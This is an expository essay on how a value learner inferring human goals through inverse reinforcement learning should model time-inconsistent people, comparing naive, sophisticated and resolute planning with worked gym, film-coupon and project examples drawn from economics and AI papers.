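# Naive, sophisticated or resolute: which model of human time inconsistency a value learner should assume

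## Preference reversals and the problem of reading goals from behaviour

People often make a plan and then prefer something else when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. For example, someone may buy a gym membership, which suggests that they want to exercise, and then not go, which suggests that they don't. A value learner is a computer system that tries to work out what a person wants from their actions. Depending on what it concludes here, it may book exercise classes for this person or cancel the membership.

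*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a contract with a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. An economist who saw only the contracts, and assumed that buyers had predicted their own attendance correctly, would have concluded that these members went at least twice a week. A value learner may also have the attendance record, but every entry in it fits two explanations. The member may have wanted to be fit and kept failing to act on it, or may never have wanted it much and misjudged the purchase.

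### Inferring a reward function from actions

Machine learning researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, which assigns each step a number for how good or bad it is for the person, before any discounting for delay. An hour of exercise might count as −16 and the better health that follows as +30. A value learner must infer these numbers from the actions of a demonstrator, the person whose behaviour it observes. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

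Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour requires a rule for how goals produce behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) calls this rule a behavioural model, a function that maps a reward function to the behaviour of a person who has those rewards. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm inverts the model by looking for reward functions that would have produced the observed actions.

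The system's designers have to supply the behavioural model, since it does not come from the data. As Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, many different pairs of reward function and planning process can generate the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the reward without assuming something about the planning. The member who stays at home may care little about fitness and plan well, or care a great deal and plan badly. This difference hardly matters for a system that only has to imitate the person, but Skalse and Abate stress that it becomes fundamental when the aim is to find out what the person prefers.

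The standard behavioural model assumes that people choose the best option, with some random error:

P(a) ∝ exp(α · Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the discounted total of the rewards the person can expect after taking action a, and α measures how reliably the person picks the option they value most. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they get closer to always picking that option. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, a person with α = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with α = 3 about 95%. This is called the Boltzmann or softmax rule. The letter α follows *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016). Many machine learning papers write β instead, but economists use β for something else.

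Developers of today's chatbots rely on the same rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers from a language model and the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically fix α at a single constant. This treats every departure from a person's real preference as random noise of the same size, with no systematic bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects to the rule as a model of human limits, because a person following it exactly would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly.

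Random noise cannot explain errors that always go in the same direction. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose that not smoking is worth more to this person. Under the noisy-choice rule, thirty straight days of smoking are then most likely at α = 0, where the smoker picks at random, and even there the probability is about one in a billion. If smoking is worth more, a high α makes the same thirty days almost certain. A learner that knows only this rule will therefore conclude that the smoker wants to smoke. It may predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

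Researchers have started to loosen the standard model. Kim and colleagues let the number of steps that a person looks ahead vary with the situation. This raised the accuracy of predicting people's next moves from 55% to 65% in a pedestrian-crossing task and from 63% to 72% in a driving task. But the model recovered a reward function consistent with the standard method's, so the better predictions do not show that it infers people's goals any better. Horter and colleagues lower α for comparisons where a second language model flags a possible cognitive bias, so that those judgements count for less. This would not be enough for the gym member, because a learner that gives less weight to the skipped sessions still cannot explain why somebody who skips them bought the membership. To explain that, it needs a model of how delay changes what a person prefers.

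### Three ways of discounting delay

A discount function d(t) gives the weight that a person puts on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1 for a reward that arrives now. Three forms dominate the literature:

- Exponential: d(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Every further step of delay takes off the same fraction. (Machine learning papers usually write γ for δ.)
- Hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a more impatient person. The first steps of delay cost a great deal and later ones progressively less.
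- Quasi-hyperbolic: the weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Everything later than now loses an extra factor β, and beyond that point the discounting is exponential.

The factor β represents the person's present bias. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), named the quasi-hyperbolic form and applied it to one person's conflicts over time. He took it from Phelps and Pollak (1968), who used it to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. The form keeps the hyperbola's steep early drop and most of the mathematical convenience of the exponential, which it equals when β = 1. In their review *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) report that estimates typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1.

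The table gives the weights for one example of each. The exponential and quasi-hyperbolic parameters are the ones Laibson used to draw his curves. The last two columns show the fraction of its weight a reward keeps when it is delayed by one step, first from now and then from two steps away.

| Discount function | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Kept, 0 to 1 | Kept, 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
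| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 97% | 97% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 59% | 99% |

The unequal percentages in the second and third rows produce preference reversals. In a preference reversal, a person prefers A to B in advance but B to A when the time comes, though only the delay has changed. For example, a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the $110 at only $55, and so takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, offered the same two payments, the person takes the $100.

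The example is simplified in that it uses money, whereas discount functions apply to pleasures and pains. As Ericson and Laibson explain, somebody with savings or credit can spend today regardless of when the payment arrives. Exercise fits the theory better because the effort is immediate and nobody can borrow against the benefit.

### Why only exponential discounting rules out reversals

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep confirming it only if their discount function is exponential. In his example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will stand by the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is the same to them then as it was in 1956.

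Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that in discrete time only exponential discounting rules out preference reversals. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward at one future date and a reward at a later one. If the ratio between the weights on the two rewards changes as the dates approach, the person will come to favour one of them. A small enough bonus added to the other reward makes the person prefer it at first but does not change the later preference, so the preference reverses. Ruling out reversals in every possible choice therefore requires the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) to equal the same constant γ at every delay t, where d(t) is the weight on a reward t steps away. Since d(0) = 1, d(t) = γ^t.

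The result holds only if the weight on a reward depends on how far off the reward is, not on its calendar date. Strotz imagined looking forward to champagne on 26 September. The date's importance stays the same as it approaches if it matters because it is a birthday, but changes if it matters because it is so many weeks away. Lattimore and Hutter show that someone who cares equally about every day up to a fixed date, and about nothing after it, never reverses a plan, even though that person is not an exponential discounter.

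People can also change their minds without having preferences that conflict over time. Ericson and Laibson describe models in which the presence of a tempting option makes a person worse off. Somebody may choose exercise when napping isn't an option and a nap when it is, without ever changing their view of either situation. So although exponential discounting of delay is enough to exclude reversals, a value learner cannot infer a hyperbolic discount function from a switch alone.

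The harm that inconsistency does depends on the situation. Lattimore and Hutter construct an example in which an agent looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward at any time, but the reward grows a little with each step it waits. At every step the agent plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it never collects anything. They also prove that an agent whose discounting is only slightly inconsistent loses only a little as a result, as judged from its starting point.

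### The gym example

Skalse and Abate give a numerical example of the gym member's conflict. A person can buy a membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home. One step after buying, at the gym, the person can exercise, which has a reward of −16, or go home, which has a reward of 0. Exercising brings a reward of 30 one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so rewards now, one step away and two steps away have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

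At the start, joining and then exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

This beats staying out, which is worth 0, and it beats joining and then going home, which is worth −1. At the gym door the person has already paid the fee, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

Going home is worth 0, so the person at the door would rather go home. The reward function is the same in both calculations, and the person has learned nothing new. Only the delays have shortened, which makes effort weigh more relative to benefit. A unit of effort weighs one and a half times as much as a unit of benefit at the start, and twice as much at the door.

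An exponential discounter could not reverse preferences in this way. The value at the start equals −1 plus γ times the value at the door, so the plan can look worthwhile at the start only if exercising will also look worthwhile at the door. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter, however, can reverse just as a hyperbolic one does. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, this person values the full plan at −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = +6 at the start but, like the hyperbolic discounter, values exercise at −1 at the door.

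With the fee and effort fixed, the hyperbolic person's preference reverses only if the benefit is between 27 and 32. Below 27, joining isn't worth it even at the start, and above 32, the person still wants to exercise at the door. So even a strongly inconsistent discount function leaves many choices unchanged, and a learner could watch such a person for a long time without seeing a reversal.

The two calculations show what the person prefers at the start and at the door. They do not show what the person will do, because that depends on how the person handles the conflict between those preferences, which a discount function does not describe. The literature describes three ways of handling it. A naive person buys the membership expecting to exercise, then reconsiders at the door and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this change of mind and does not buy. A resolute person buys the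 membership and exercises because that was the best plan at the start.

The naive, sophisticated and resolute models coincide under exponential discounting, as Skalse and Abate prove, so designers of standard IRL systems have never had to choose between them. With any other discount function, a designer who wants to infer goals from behaviour has to pick one or find a method that doesn't rely on any of them. Skalse and Abate define all three and work out what a learner can infer under each, but they say that the question of which best fits human behaviour is outside the scope of their paper.

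## The naive model: people who do not foresee their own reversals

A naive person plans as if their future selves will share today's preferences. They choose the best plan by those preferences and take its first step. Then they plan again from wherever that step has led, ignoring the old plan and counting all delays from the new moment. They see no need to bind themselves to a plan, because each time they fully expect to carry it out.

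### Planning again at every step

Computer scientists have turned this procedure into an algorithm for a person working through a network of tasks. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that Kleinberg and Oren introduced in 2014. The person counts the effort of the next task in full and multiplies the effort of every later task by β. They choose the route to the goal with the lowest total, do its first task and recalculate. If even the lowest total is more than β times the reward for finishing, they give up.

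Belova and colleagues give the example of an engineer called Bob, who has β = 1/2 and so counts a future reward of 36 as 18. He starts a route of three tasks that take 10, 8 and 8 units of work. He counts this as 10 + (8 + 8)/2 = 18, which is just acceptable. After the first task he can switch to a different route, with a small task of 1 unit and then two tasks of 10 units each. He would have refused that route at the start, when it came to 10 + (1 + 10 + 10)/2 = 20.5. Once he has finished the first task, however, it comes to 1 + (10 + 10)/2 = 11, while his original plan comes to 8 + 8/2 = 12. Bob switches, and does 31 units of work instead of 26. His manager had added the small task to get him to do an evaluation he would otherwise have skipped. Anyone who knows that a person is naive can use this method to lead them into work they would have turned down in advance.

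Skalse and Abate express the same idea as a value for each action:

Q^N(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + max_π V^{π,1}(s′) ]

Here s is the person's current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows and R is the reward for that step. V^{π,1}(s′) is the discounted total of the later rewards if the person follows plan π from s′ onwards. The 1 means discounting starts one step along, so the first of these rewards has weight d(1), the next d(2) and so on. E averages over chance events. The term max_π represents the naive person's mistake of assuming that they will later follow whichever plan looks best today.

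In the gym example, this term means that a naive person expects to exercise, so they join. At the door they recalculate and go home, wasting the fee. Skalse and Abate add choice noise by replacing Q with Q^N in the Boltzmann rule. A naive person at the door then still exercises 27% of the time at α = 1 and 5% at α = 3.

Evans and colleagues model the naive person as a short program that predicts its later choices by running itself with the delay increased by one. Resetting the delay to zero instead makes the person sophisticated. The naive person expects to make random errors in future, but does not expect to change their mind.

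### From Strotz to O'Donoghue and Rabin

Strotz drew a naive person's spending as a chain of short arcs, each the start of a plan that the person then replaces. If they reconsider continuously, they follow each plan only for the instant in which they make it. He called people who do not notice that they keep replacing their plans spendthrifts, and he saw the same pattern in resolutions to start saving next month. In 1968, Pollak found that naive and sophisticated planning lead to identical saving when utility is logarithmic.

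Akerlof's 1991 account of procrastination assumed that people have naive beliefs, while Laibson's papers of the 1990s assumed sophisticated ones. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin complained that economists assumed one or the other without arguing for it, and compared the two. They define naivety using a task that a person must do exactly once. A naive person does the task now if no later date looks better by their current preferences. Otherwise they wait, expecting to behave from then on like someone with no present bias.

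In 2001 the same two economists added an intermediate case. In their model, each person has a perceived present bias, β̂, the β they believe their future selves will have. A fully naive person has β̂ = 1 and a sophisticated person has β̂ = β. A partially naive person, with β̂ between β and 1, expects to be present-biased in the future, but less than they will be.

### Naive people and myopic people

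Many economists use "myopic" and "naive" interchangeably, as Lotito does when reviewing this literature in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Reserving "myopic" for people who do not plan at all is useful because their goals differ from those of naive people, even when both act in the same way.

Lotito recounts Hammond's 1976 example of a person who would most like to try an addictive drug and stop in time. Their second choice is never to start, and they least want to become an addict. Once they have started, they would rather continue than stop. A naive person starts, intending to stop, but becomes an addict. A myopic person who enjoys the drug does the same without intending to stop. A value learner cannot distinguish these two people from their actions alone.

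The two behave differently in the gym example because the fee comes before any benefit. Skalse and Abate define a "bounded planning" discount function, which gives full weight to rewards up to n steps away and none to anything later. A person with n = 0 considers only the present step, so they never pay the fee. With n = 1 they count the effort but not the benefit, so they still don't join. With n = 2 they join, and at the door they also exercise, since the effort and the benefit add up to −16 + 30, which is positive. No value of n makes a person join and then go home. A short horizon can cause reversals in other tasks, but here, random error aside, only someone who gave weight to the distant benefit would have paid the fee.

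### What naive people do

In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, to this person, who has β = 1/2. On the first Saturday the last film counts as 6.5, which is more than 3, so a naive person waits. On the second, 6.5 is still more than 5, so the person waits again. On the third, that night's film is worth 8, which is more than 6.5, so the person uses the coupon.

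For two weeks this person would have said they planned to see the fourth film. That forecast was honest but wrong. A value learner that models a person as naive can therefore use their forecasts as evidence of what they want, but not of what they will do. The mistake also helped this person somewhat, because it led them to skip the two weakest films. When the unpleasant part comes first, as with writing a report, the same reasoning leads naive people to put the task off repeatedly.

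A naive person also has no use for commitment devices, which are arrangements people make to restrict or penalise their own future choices. If a friend offered to lock the coupon away until the fourth Saturday, the person would see nothing to gain, since they already expect to wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that offering such devices never changes what naive people do, provided people do not bind themselves when they are indifferent. Somebody who pays for a device that does nothing except restrict them is therefore not fully naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of some sophistication, and they think that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

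### Why a value learner might assume naivety

With the naive model, a designer has to specify a discount function and a level of choice noise, but not what the demonstrator believes about their own willpower. The model already assumes that demonstrators expect to follow their current plans. Any other expectation complicates the calculation, because the person's choice today then depends on how they expect to choose next week, which depends on how they expect to choose the week after.

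The naive model is also mathematically convenient. Skalse and Abate prove that in any task that must end within a fixed number of steps, Q^N exists and is unique, and that a person is naive exactly when they only take actions that maximise it. Neither result holds for sophisticated people, who can differ in the value they put on the same action in the same situation, so Skalse and Abate need a tie-breaking rule to define a single sophisticated value. A naive person's values also depend only on their current situation. To predict a resolute person, a learner would need to know when that person made their plan, which records of behaviour rarely include.

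The model's most useful feature for inferring goals is that a person's first steps reveal what they hoped to do. Evans and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way. She could have gone to a closer branch of the same donut shop, so her route makes no sense if she wanted donuts all along. Their learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, this single walk gives both a lower and an upper limit on how much she values the cafe. She must value it more than the donuts, or she would not have headed for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the shop.

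This inference works only if the learner can rule out other explanations. Evans and colleagues showed the same route to people who had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice and knew that the walker was familiar with the area. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation. A separate group of 31 people, who were not given this information and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested that the walker did not know about the closer shop or preferred the second one.

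### Why don't naive people learn?

The main theoretical objection to the naive model is that people who keep breaking their plans should eventually notice. Strotz raised it himself, writing that such a person "may learn to distrust his future behaviour". Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, observes that models of naive people usually avoid the problem by assuming that beliefs never change, which amounts to assuming that people get no feedback.

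Ali turns the objection into a formal argument. In each period a person either commits to an activity such as exercise or leaves the decision open. They do not know how strong their self-control is and can learn this only by leaving the decision open and seeing what they do. Suppose someone with strong self-control would exercise on 60% of open days and someone with weak self-control on 20%. A skipped day is then twice as likely if self-control is weak (80% against 40%). A person who starts 90% sure that their self-control is strong has odds of 9 to 1. Four skipped days in a row change the odds to 9 to 16, which lowers their confidence to 36%.

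Optimists cannot stay wrong for ever, because as long as they trust themselves they leave the decision open and keep collecting evidence. Pessimists can, since a person who always commits never finds out that they could have managed without committing. Ali also proves that people who can put savings into assets that are hard to sell will eventually commit as well as if they had foreseen their overspending perfectly.

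These results describe the long run. Ali accepts that people may start out optimistic and learn slowly, especially in unfamiliar settings, where they have to learn at the same time how tempted they will be and how much they value the activity. Many important decisions, such as choosing a degree, come up too rarely for anyone to learn much from them.

Even frequent feedback may not correct naivety if people blame each failure on something else. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model a person who remembers what they did but not why, and who never gives up a flattering view of their own motives. Suppose a gym member has β = 0.5 and δ = 1 but believes their β is 0.8, and exercise takes an effort of 16 now for a benefit of 30 later. With a β of 0.8, exercising would have been worth −16 + 0.8 × 30 = +8 at the door, yet they remember going home. To explain this,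 they have to conclude that the benefit is below 20 or that the effort is above 24. The member is in effect doing inverse reinforcement learning on themselves with the wrong behavioural model, and gets the wrong reward function. A value learner could not correct the error by asking the member how much they value exercise, because they would sincerely give too low an answer.

Heidhues and colleagues find that a person with a false belief about their self-control often ends up predicting their own behaviour well as long as their circumstances stay the same. A smoker may correctly expect to keep smoking through a stressful period at work, but wrongly expect to quit when it ends. This explains how someone can hold the false belief through years of contrary evidence, although the model assumes the belief is fixed and does not explain why. Accepting this account also means giving up part of the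 naive model, because a fully naive person would keep making wrong forecasts even in a familiar routine.

People may also put off learning about themselves. In the model in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019), a person must spend a period reflecting on their past behaviour to learn from it, and cannot work on a task in the same period. Reflecting today would lead them to do the unpleasant task sooner, so they prefer to reflect tomorrow and wrongly expect that they will. Christensen and Murooka prove that this can go on even when reflection has no other drawback, under hyperbolic discounting though not under quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The result depends on people having to choose to learn. If evidence changed their beliefs automatically, as in Ali's model, they could not postpone learning. Other economists whose work Christensen and Murooka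 review suggest that people avoid the truth to protect their self-esteem, or stay ignorant of their abilities to keep themselves motivated.

For a value learner, the strength of the objection depends on how familiar the demonstrator is with the decision. The naive model is reasonable for someone joining a gym for the first time, who has had little chance to learn. It is much less plausible for a member renewing for the fifth year at a gym they hardly visit. By then they have probably either learned how weak their self-control is, as Ali's argument implies, or come to underestimate how much exercise is worth to them.

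## The sophisticated model: people who plan around their future selves

A sophisticated person correctly predicts when they will change their mind, and picks the best plan among those they will carry out. For example, someone who has paid for four years of unused gym membership, and now predicts that they still won't go, would not renew it. According to Lotito, Strotz called this "consistent planning", and Hammond renamed it "sophisticated" choice in 1976.

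### Working backwards from the last decision

Economists usually treat sophisticated planning as a game between a person's successive selves. Laibson models a consumer who makes decisions over T periods as T players, each controlling one period. Each player chooses what they prefer, given what the later players will do. The resulting strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Recent work such as *Variance strikes back* (2025), which studies games among several time-inconsistent people, still defines sophistication this way.

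If the task has a known end, backward induction gives the person's choices. It first finds what the person will do at the last decision, then moves to the decision before that, taking the later choice as settled, and so on back to the start.

In the gym example, the last decision comes at the door, where the person will prefer to go home. Joining and exercising would be worth +1, but the person knows at the start that they would not go through with it. They therefore choose between joining and then going home, which is worth −1, and not joining, which is worth 0, so they don't join.

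The same reasoning applies to Hammond's drug example. A sophisticated person knows they would not stop once they started, so the real choice is between addiction and abstinence, and they never start. They get their second choice, whereas a naive person gets their third. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that some sophisticated people might even buy more of an addictive good after a permanent price rise, because the high price protects them from becoming addicted later.

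### The formal definition and its difficulties

Skalse and Abate define sophistication as a property of a policy π, a rule for what the person does in each situation. A policy is sophisticated if every action it prescribes maximises

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + V^{π,1}(s′) ]

This is the naive formula without the max, because a sophisticated person counts the rewards they will get by following π itself. The definition is circular, since π must be the best response to itself. In a task that always ends within a fixed number of steps, backward induction removes the circularity, and Skalse and Abate use it to prove that a sophisticated policy always exists.

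There may be several sophisticated plans. In one example, a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait. If they wait, they choose at the next step between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 one step later. Both options are worth 1 to them by then, so they have no preference. At the start, though, they prefer the reward of 2, which is worth 2/3 to them, over the reward of 1, which is worth 1/2.

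Someone who will later take the 2 should therefore wait. Someone who will later take the 1 is indifferent between waiting and taking the 1/2 now, so taking it now is also sophisticated. If a person mixes these two policies by tossing a coin at each step, waiting is worth 7/12, the average of 1/2 and 2/3. That is more than 1/2, so the person should always wait. But they wait only half the time, so the mixture is not sophisticated even though both policies are.

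To assign each action a single value, a learner therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. Skalse and Abate assume that people choose with equal probability between actions they value equally, which gives exactly one set of values in any task with a fixed maximum length. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume instead that an indifferent person does the task now. They point out that exact ties arise only for special combinations of numbers, so in short tasks the choice of rule will rarely matter.

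Two learners that both assume sophistication can make noticeably different predictions, depending on whether they assume people foresee their own random errors. Skalse and Abate put their sophisticated values into the Boltzmann rule, but calculate those values as if the person's later selves made no random errors. Evans and colleagues' program lets people anticipate these errors. At α = 1, a person at the gym door exercises 27% of the time. Someone who foresaw this would value joining at −0.46 rather than −1, and would join 39% of the time rather than 27%.

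Tasks without a fixed end are harder to handle because there is no last decision to reason backward from. Skalse and Abate describe a person who can repeatedly choose between a small treat and a long path to a large reward. If the person expects to take the treat every time, they would rather start on the path now, but if they expect to start on the path next time, they would rather have one more treat first. Neither always taking the treat nor always choosing the path is stable, so a sophisticated person who follows the same rule every time has to choose at random.

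*Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) conjectures that a model of repeated investment may have several equilibria, each with its own values. The same reward function could then lead to different behaviour, and a learner would have to assume which equilibrium the person is in. Harris and Laibson (2012), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, avoid the problem for saving decisions by shrinking "the present" to an instant. They prove that the equilibrium is then unique if the returns on savings are uncertain.

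### What sophisticated people do

Unlike naive people, sophisticated people have a reason to want commitment devices. Suppose the gym charges members a penalty of 2 if they turn back at the door. Going home is now worth −2 and exercising is still worth −1, so the person will exercise. They foresee this, value the whole plan at +1 and join, and they never pay the penalty. They would choose this contract over an ordinary membership, even though the penalty is the only difference. Such contracts may be hard to find because, as Laibson notes, American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the other party's loss.

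People can also avoid temptation on their own, for example by taking a longer route that doesn't pass the donut shop. Sometimes they can use the task itself as a commitment device. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, films worth 6, 11 and 21 are showing on three successive Saturdays, and β = 1/2. A sophisticated person with one coupon uses it on the first film. With two coupons, they skip the first film. They can use only one coupon a week, so skipping the first film commits them to seeing the two better ones.

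The model also predicts that people will turn down worthwhile projects because they don't trust themselves to carry them out well. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) found that a larger reward does not always motivate a sophisticated person better. Suppose that β = 1/2 and a project starts with a task of 6 units of work. The person can then finish with either one task of 8 units or a task of 2 units followed by one of 11.

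- If the reward is 21, the person counts it as 10.5 until they have finished. They know they would abandon the task of 11, so after the first task they will choose the task of 8. At the start this route costs 6 + 8/2 = 10, and they accept.
- If the reward is 24, they count it as 12 and would complete the task of 11. After the first task they will therefore choose the easier start, which costs 2 + 11/2 = 7.5 rather than 8. At the start this longer route costs 6 + 13/2 = 12.5, and they refuse.

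Even the longer route takes only 19 units of work for a reward of 24. A naive person would accept the project expecting to take the shorter route, then switch to the longer one and finish. A learner that assumed exponential discounting could not easily explain why someone would accept a project for a reward of 21 but refuse it for 24.

### Foresight without self-control

A sophisticated person can predict their own behaviour but has no more willpower than a naive one, and is just as reluctant to exercise at the gym door. Foresight can even make people give in to temptation sooner.

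O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with the film coupon from the previous section. The films are again worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β = 1/2. The table works backwards from the last Saturday.

| Saturday | Value of that night's film | If the person waits | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 13 | Not possible | None | Use the coupon |
| Third | 8 | They see the fourth film | 6.5 | Use the coupon |
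| Second | 5 | They see the third film | 4 | Use the coupon |
| First | 3 | They see the second film | 2.5 | Use the coupon |

The sophisticated person sees the first film, which is the worst, while the naive person waits until the third Saturday and sees a film worth 8. On the first Saturday, both would have valued the third film at 4 and the first at 3. The sophisticated person therefore does worse by their initial preferences, because they correctly expected to give in later and saw no point in waiting.

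Even a weak present bias can cause a large loss this way. Suppose there are twenty Saturdays, each film is 8% better than the one before, and β = 0.9. Next week's film is always worth 0.9 × 1.08 ≈ 0.97 times as much as tonight's, so a sophisticated person sees the first film, although the last is worth over four times as much. A naive person waits until the nineteenth Saturday.

Foresight helps when the unpleasant part comes first. Suppose the person has to miss one of the original four films to write a report. A naive person keeps putting it off and misses the best film. A sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday and misses a film worth 5, because they know they would otherwise delay until the last week. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task must be done once and has an immediate cost, sophisticated people always do at least as well as naive people in the long run.

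Sophisticated people can also overcompensate. In another example, again with β = 1/2, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and miss that day's sport on television. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, and the broadcasts are worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively. Saturday is best in the long run, at 18 − 8 = 10. But the student knows that on Saturday they would put the work off until Sunday, so they write the paper on Friday. A value learner would be wrong to take this promptness as a sign of patience.

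### The case for assuming sophistication

Most economists who model present bias assume that people are sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that this fits the standard assumption of rational expectations, under which people's beliefs about the future are correct on average. The model therefore avoids the main objection to naivety, that people should eventually learn from their broken plans, because sophisticated people have no broken plans to learn from. A sophisticated person's forecasts are good evidence of what they will do, but not of what they would like to do. Someone who says "I'd never go" when offered a gym membership may still wish they would go.

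The model also explains why people restrict themselves, sometimes at a financial cost. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart* reports that Laibson schedules appointments for 9 a.m. to keep himself from sleeping late. Laibson argues that much of household saving works the same way, because people keep their wealth in homes and pensions that they cannot quickly spend. At the end of 1994, over two-thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets was illiquid. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since people also buy homes to live in and, as Laibson acknowledges, may hold illiquid assets for their high returns.

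O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that awareness of a self-control problem sometimes makes its effects worse. They therefore reject assuming sophistication on the grounds that it seems the more cautious departure from standard theory, which may be why some economists assume it. They advise economists not to rely on sophistication alone, and to check which results come from present bias and which from people's awareness of it.

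### Objections

One objection is that sophisticated planning takes too much calculation. The person has to work out what they would do in every situation that might arise, including those they will end up avoiding. They also have to keep track of each reward and its timing, because they cannot pass a single value back from each decision to the one before. Exercising is worth −1 at the gym door, but the same effort and benefit add −8 + 10 = +2 to the value of joining.

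Predicting future choices takes more computation if people foresee other biases too. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) models people who know that they are present-biased and reluctant to abandon anything they have already put effort into. They must predict their choices at every stage of a task for every amount of effort they might have spent by then. The paper gives a reasonably efficient algorithm for this, so the computation need not prevent a value learner from using the model. It seems less plausible that people do this calculation in their heads, although someone who has skipped the gym for years can predict, without backward induction, that they will skip it again.

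The model also assumes that people know their own present bias exactly, and a small mistake can completely change what they do. The gym member with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 expects to exercise if they believe their β at the door will be above 16/30, or about 0.53. If they believe it will be 0.54, they join and then go home, as a fully naive person would. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) found very few sophisticated people in a laboratory experiment, though the experiment tested choices between lotteries rather than choices over time.

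Finally, the model assumes that people cannot bind themselves just by making up their minds. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* defines a sophisticated investor as someone who knows they are inconsistent and cannot commit to a strategy for more than one period. A person who could decide to exercise and then do it would have no reason to stay away from the gym.

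## The resolute model: people who keep to the plan they made

A resolute person can decide to exercise and then do it, even if they would rather go home when the time comes. Judged by preferences at the start, they get +1 by joining and exercising, while the naive person gets −1 and the sophisticated person gets 0. In Hammond's drug example, the resolute person tries the drug and stops in time.

### Counting delays from the start of the plan

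A resolute person keeps counting delays from the moment they made the plan, whereas naive and sophisticated people count them from the present. At the gym door, a resolute person still gives the effort of exercising a weight of 1/2 and the benefit a weight of 1/3. Exercising is therefore worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2, and going home is worth 0.

Skalse and Abate call a policy resolute if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy would bring more reward from that point on by these original weights. The value of an action then depends on t, the number of steps since the start:

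Q^R(s, t, a) = E[ d(t) · R(s, a, s′) + max_π V^{π,t+1}(s′) ]

V^{π,t+1} is the discounted total of the later rewards, starting with weight d(t+1). (Skalse and Abate print the formula without the factor d(t). Without it, exercising would be worth −16 + 10 = −6 at the door and the resolute person would go home, which contradicts Skalse and Abate's account of the example.) At t = 0 the formula is the same as the naive one, so a naive person in effect makes a new resolute plan at every step.

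With choice noise at α = 1, a resolute person at the door exercises 88% of the time, compared with 27% for a naive person. Because d(t) shrinks over time, the differences in value between options shrink too, and the modeled person makes more random errors the longer the plan runs. This effect comes from the formula, not from findings about people, and a designer can remove it by dividing the values by d(t).

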